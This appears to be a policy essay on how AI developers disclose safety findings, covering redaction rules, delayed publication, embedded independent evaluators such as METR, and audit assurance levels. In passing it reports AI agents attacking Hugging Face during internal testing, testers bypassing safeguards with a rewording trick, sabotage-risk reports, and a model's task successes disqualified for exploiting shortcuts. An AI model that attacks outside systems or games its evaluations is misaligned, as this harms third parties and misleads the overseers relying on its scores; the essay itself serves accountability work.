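In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He also committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026).

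Amodei also proposed a rule for redacting those evaluators' reports. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the developer may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

This rule improves on SB 53 by explicitly prohibiting the abuse that most worries outsiders. But a violation depends on the company's motive, which is hard to prove, and many findings are both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. For example, if evaluators found that a model's safeguards failed because the company had trained it in an unusual way, the company could remove that explanation to protect its training method. "Commercially sensitive" may also cover more than "trade secret".

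Someone who has read the redacted text can judge a developer's stated reasons for removing it. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to protecting intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public-safety redaction.

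METR nevertheless concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. In a pilot review the year before, METR (2025) had also found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. These verdicts deserve more weight than a company's assurance, although the public still has to trust METR.

### Publishing after a delay

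Many details are dangerous only for a time. Security researchers have long dealt with this by giving software makers a deadline for fixing a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a maker 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so users can install it. If there is no fix, the team publishes at the deadline or, sometimes, after a short extension. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, uses 45 days.

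Suppose testers found the rewording trick on 1 March. Under Project Zero's rule, the details would come out on 19 April if the developer repaired the safeguard on 20 March. If the developer did nothing, the details would still come out on 30 May, so it would have a strong reason to repair the safeguard quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum's example of a 12-month wait is long for a frontier model. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a report published after a year would often describe a model that few people still used. The report could help historians and testers but would come too late to influence most customers.

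Disclosure deadlines work for software because the person who finds a flaw can usually publish it without the maker's consent. When a developer finds a weakness in its own model, no outsider can hold it to a deadline, so it could set one and then extend it. A fixed period also makes less sense for a downloadable model, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

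A short notice can come out before the details. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. An AI developer could similarly announce in early March that testers had bypassed its safeguards and that it would explain how by 30 May. Attackers would learn little from this, and outsiders could hold the developer to the date.

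### A release date or a calendar

A rule also has to specify what triggers disclosure. SB 53 ties its public reports to a model's release and its confidential summaries of internal use to a calendar schedule.

Tying a report to a release gives customers the results when they can first use the model. But it also means that an unfinished report can delay a launch the company is eager to complete. Safety staff may have days to finish work that deserves weeks, and managers may prefer a thin report to a late one. A release rule also misses models that a company uses only internally, and it can give the impression that the danger begins at release. Models can cause harm earlier, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing in the summer of 2026.

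Publishing on a fixed schedule avoids the rush before a launch, because staff know the date in advance and no launch depends on it. The reports can cover internal models, and their timing reveals less about when the next product is coming. But readers may have to wait for results after a model is released. If a company publishes every 90 days and is equally likely to release a model on any day, the average wait is 45 days.

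The results also go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of part of that report on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. When reports are published on a fixed schedule, readers have to treat results for an older model as evidence about newer ones. This is reasonable if progress is slow and the safeguards are stronger than they need to be, but Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer.

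Each rule can cover what the other misses. A short statement at release could give the conclusion and the main scores, and a quarterly report could give the methods and cover internal models. A large jump in an internal model's ability could trigger an extra report, though probably only the developer would know that the jump had happened. The developer would still choose its release date, but it could not delay the quarterly report by delaying a launch.

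Anthropic's reports suggest that a regular schedule can produce real disclosure. Mowshowitz was sceptical at first, but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His favourable verdict was conditional on the company not silently omitting the worst.

### Outsiders who read the full evidence

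Independent checking, in which outsiders read material the public cannot see and publish their conclusions, is meant to test that condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot create well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Under its proposed scheme, the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator receive the auditor's full report, while everyone else may get a summary or a redacted version.

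A published verdict should also include a statement of how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, while at the highest they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

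An embedded assessment gives evaluators more access than a review of documents. They usually work in the developer's offices, where they can test internal systems, question staff and read records. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in the first assessment of this kind. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack.

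Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public reporting for such assessments. Here they are applied to the invented evaluation:

| Level | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that outsiders had looked |
| A statement that the review took place | Which developer the outsiders visited, why and when |
| A summary report | That the trial was sound, the model crossed the limit and a simple trick beat the safeguards, with the reviewers' access and recommendations |
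| A detailed report | How the reviewers checked the marking and repeated the attack, the evidence for each finding, and what remained uncertain |

A bare statement that a visit took place may mislead readers, because they can take the visit itself as a sign that all is well. A summary gives readers the verdict but no way to test it, and the parties may disagree about what to include, such as a near miss that harmed nobody. A detailed report lets other specialists find mistakes, but it takes longer to approve for release and could expose more weaknesses and trade secrets.

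Some contracts might include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the visit. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let companies withhold bad findings, so over several reviews the public would see only the good ones. Suppose ten companies host reviews, four of which go badly, and all four block publication. A reader would find six favourable reports and four statements giving only the purpose and dates of a visit, and would have good reason to treat those statements as bad news.

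Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have narrow rights to redact them, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out and why it rejected the others. Researchers at the Belfer Center usually could not find such a response to the published findings they studied.

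Actual agreements have been looser. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face investigation, except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The published report still described the evidence, the limits on the investigators' access and the significance of the redactions. The terms didn't guarantee that much disclosure, and a company under more pressure might have redacted more. A broader METR report covering four developers didn't need any company's approval, but METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

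### What METR could publish about Anthropic

By autumn 2026, METR had a record of disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR drew on non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see how METR's judgement changed.

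In October, Anthropic gave a METR team closer access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

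The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

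METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the evidence it could not discuss was hard to describe without revealing it.

Anthropic's reason is serious, since details of how AI speeds up research could intensify the race between developers. The redactions are also compatible with Amodei's rule, because they left the conclusions in place. But the rule guarantees little, because it lets a company remove most of the support for an unfavourable conclusion as long as the conclusion itself stays. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of specialists would have been useful in assessing it.

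METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a private reading can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had less than doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was that AI multiplied the pace by just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative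 than "less than two".

The public statement was probably accurate as a best guess, but it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold. Similarly, saying only that the invented model "crossed the threshold" hides whether it gained 21 points or 60. A reader with both versions noticed the omission, which a rule about redacting findings might not have caught.

### Who can overrule the company or the checker

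Evaluators who find a serious problem need somewhere to report it if the company does nothing. Charnock and colleagues suggest going first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases sending a largely unredacted report to a government agency. Developers may be reluctant to invite evaluators who can report them to the government. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which quotes what the company told officials, may add to that reluctance.

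As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can choose its evaluators and end their access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Nobody could make OpenAI honour that pledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators, which could mean that the company no longer decides whether to admit them.

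The evaluators may be too lenient, since they work alongside the people they assess and may hope for another contract or a job. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake would have a financial reason to avoid offending developers.

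Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Charnock and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before evaluators join a company they have assessed, and a review of the findings by colleagues who were not embedded at the company. Using two evaluation organisations would also help, since each would know that the other could publish a different verdict from the same evidence.

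### Smaller claims for hidden evidence

Some evidence may be too dangerous to show even to a trusted panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit what a researcher could claim according to who can see the evidence. A claim has full weight if the evidence is public, and is strong but qualified if only a confidential panel can see it. If nobody outside can see the evidence, the researcher can include the claim as background but cannot use it to support a statement that the model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

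Suppose the invented developer repairs its safeguard and wants to claim that the model is now safe to release. If it publishes the new test, it can make that claim and let readers judge it. If it shows the test only to a panel, it can say that independent reviewers examined the evidence, and describe what they saw. If it shows the test to nobody, it can say that it ran an internal test and found the result reassuring, but cannot offer this as proof that the model is safe.

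The proposal penalizes the party that chooses secrecy, without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material. A company that exaggerates the sensitivity of its evidence loses the use of it. The other arrangements mostly lack such a penalty.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) applies a similar principle to weak testing. In one AISI test of hacking ability, raising the model's computing budget tenfold improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that setup, not as the most the model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting shortcuts. A reader who could not learn about that review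 should have had less confidence in either estimate.

A conference can enforce a rule like this only on the papers it accepts. A developer can still announce on its own website that its model is safe, and the press may leave out any qualifications. A regulator could extend the rule by refusing to count a safety claim in a published report unless the public or an approved reviewer had seen the evidence.

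Such a rule should treat warnings differently from reassurances. Readers had good reason to act on Anthropic and OpenAI's December warning about cryptography, even though the companies withheld their methods. If the warning had been false, readers who acted on it would have wasted money and effort, whereas relying on a false assurance that a model cannot help someone make a virus could lead to many deaths.
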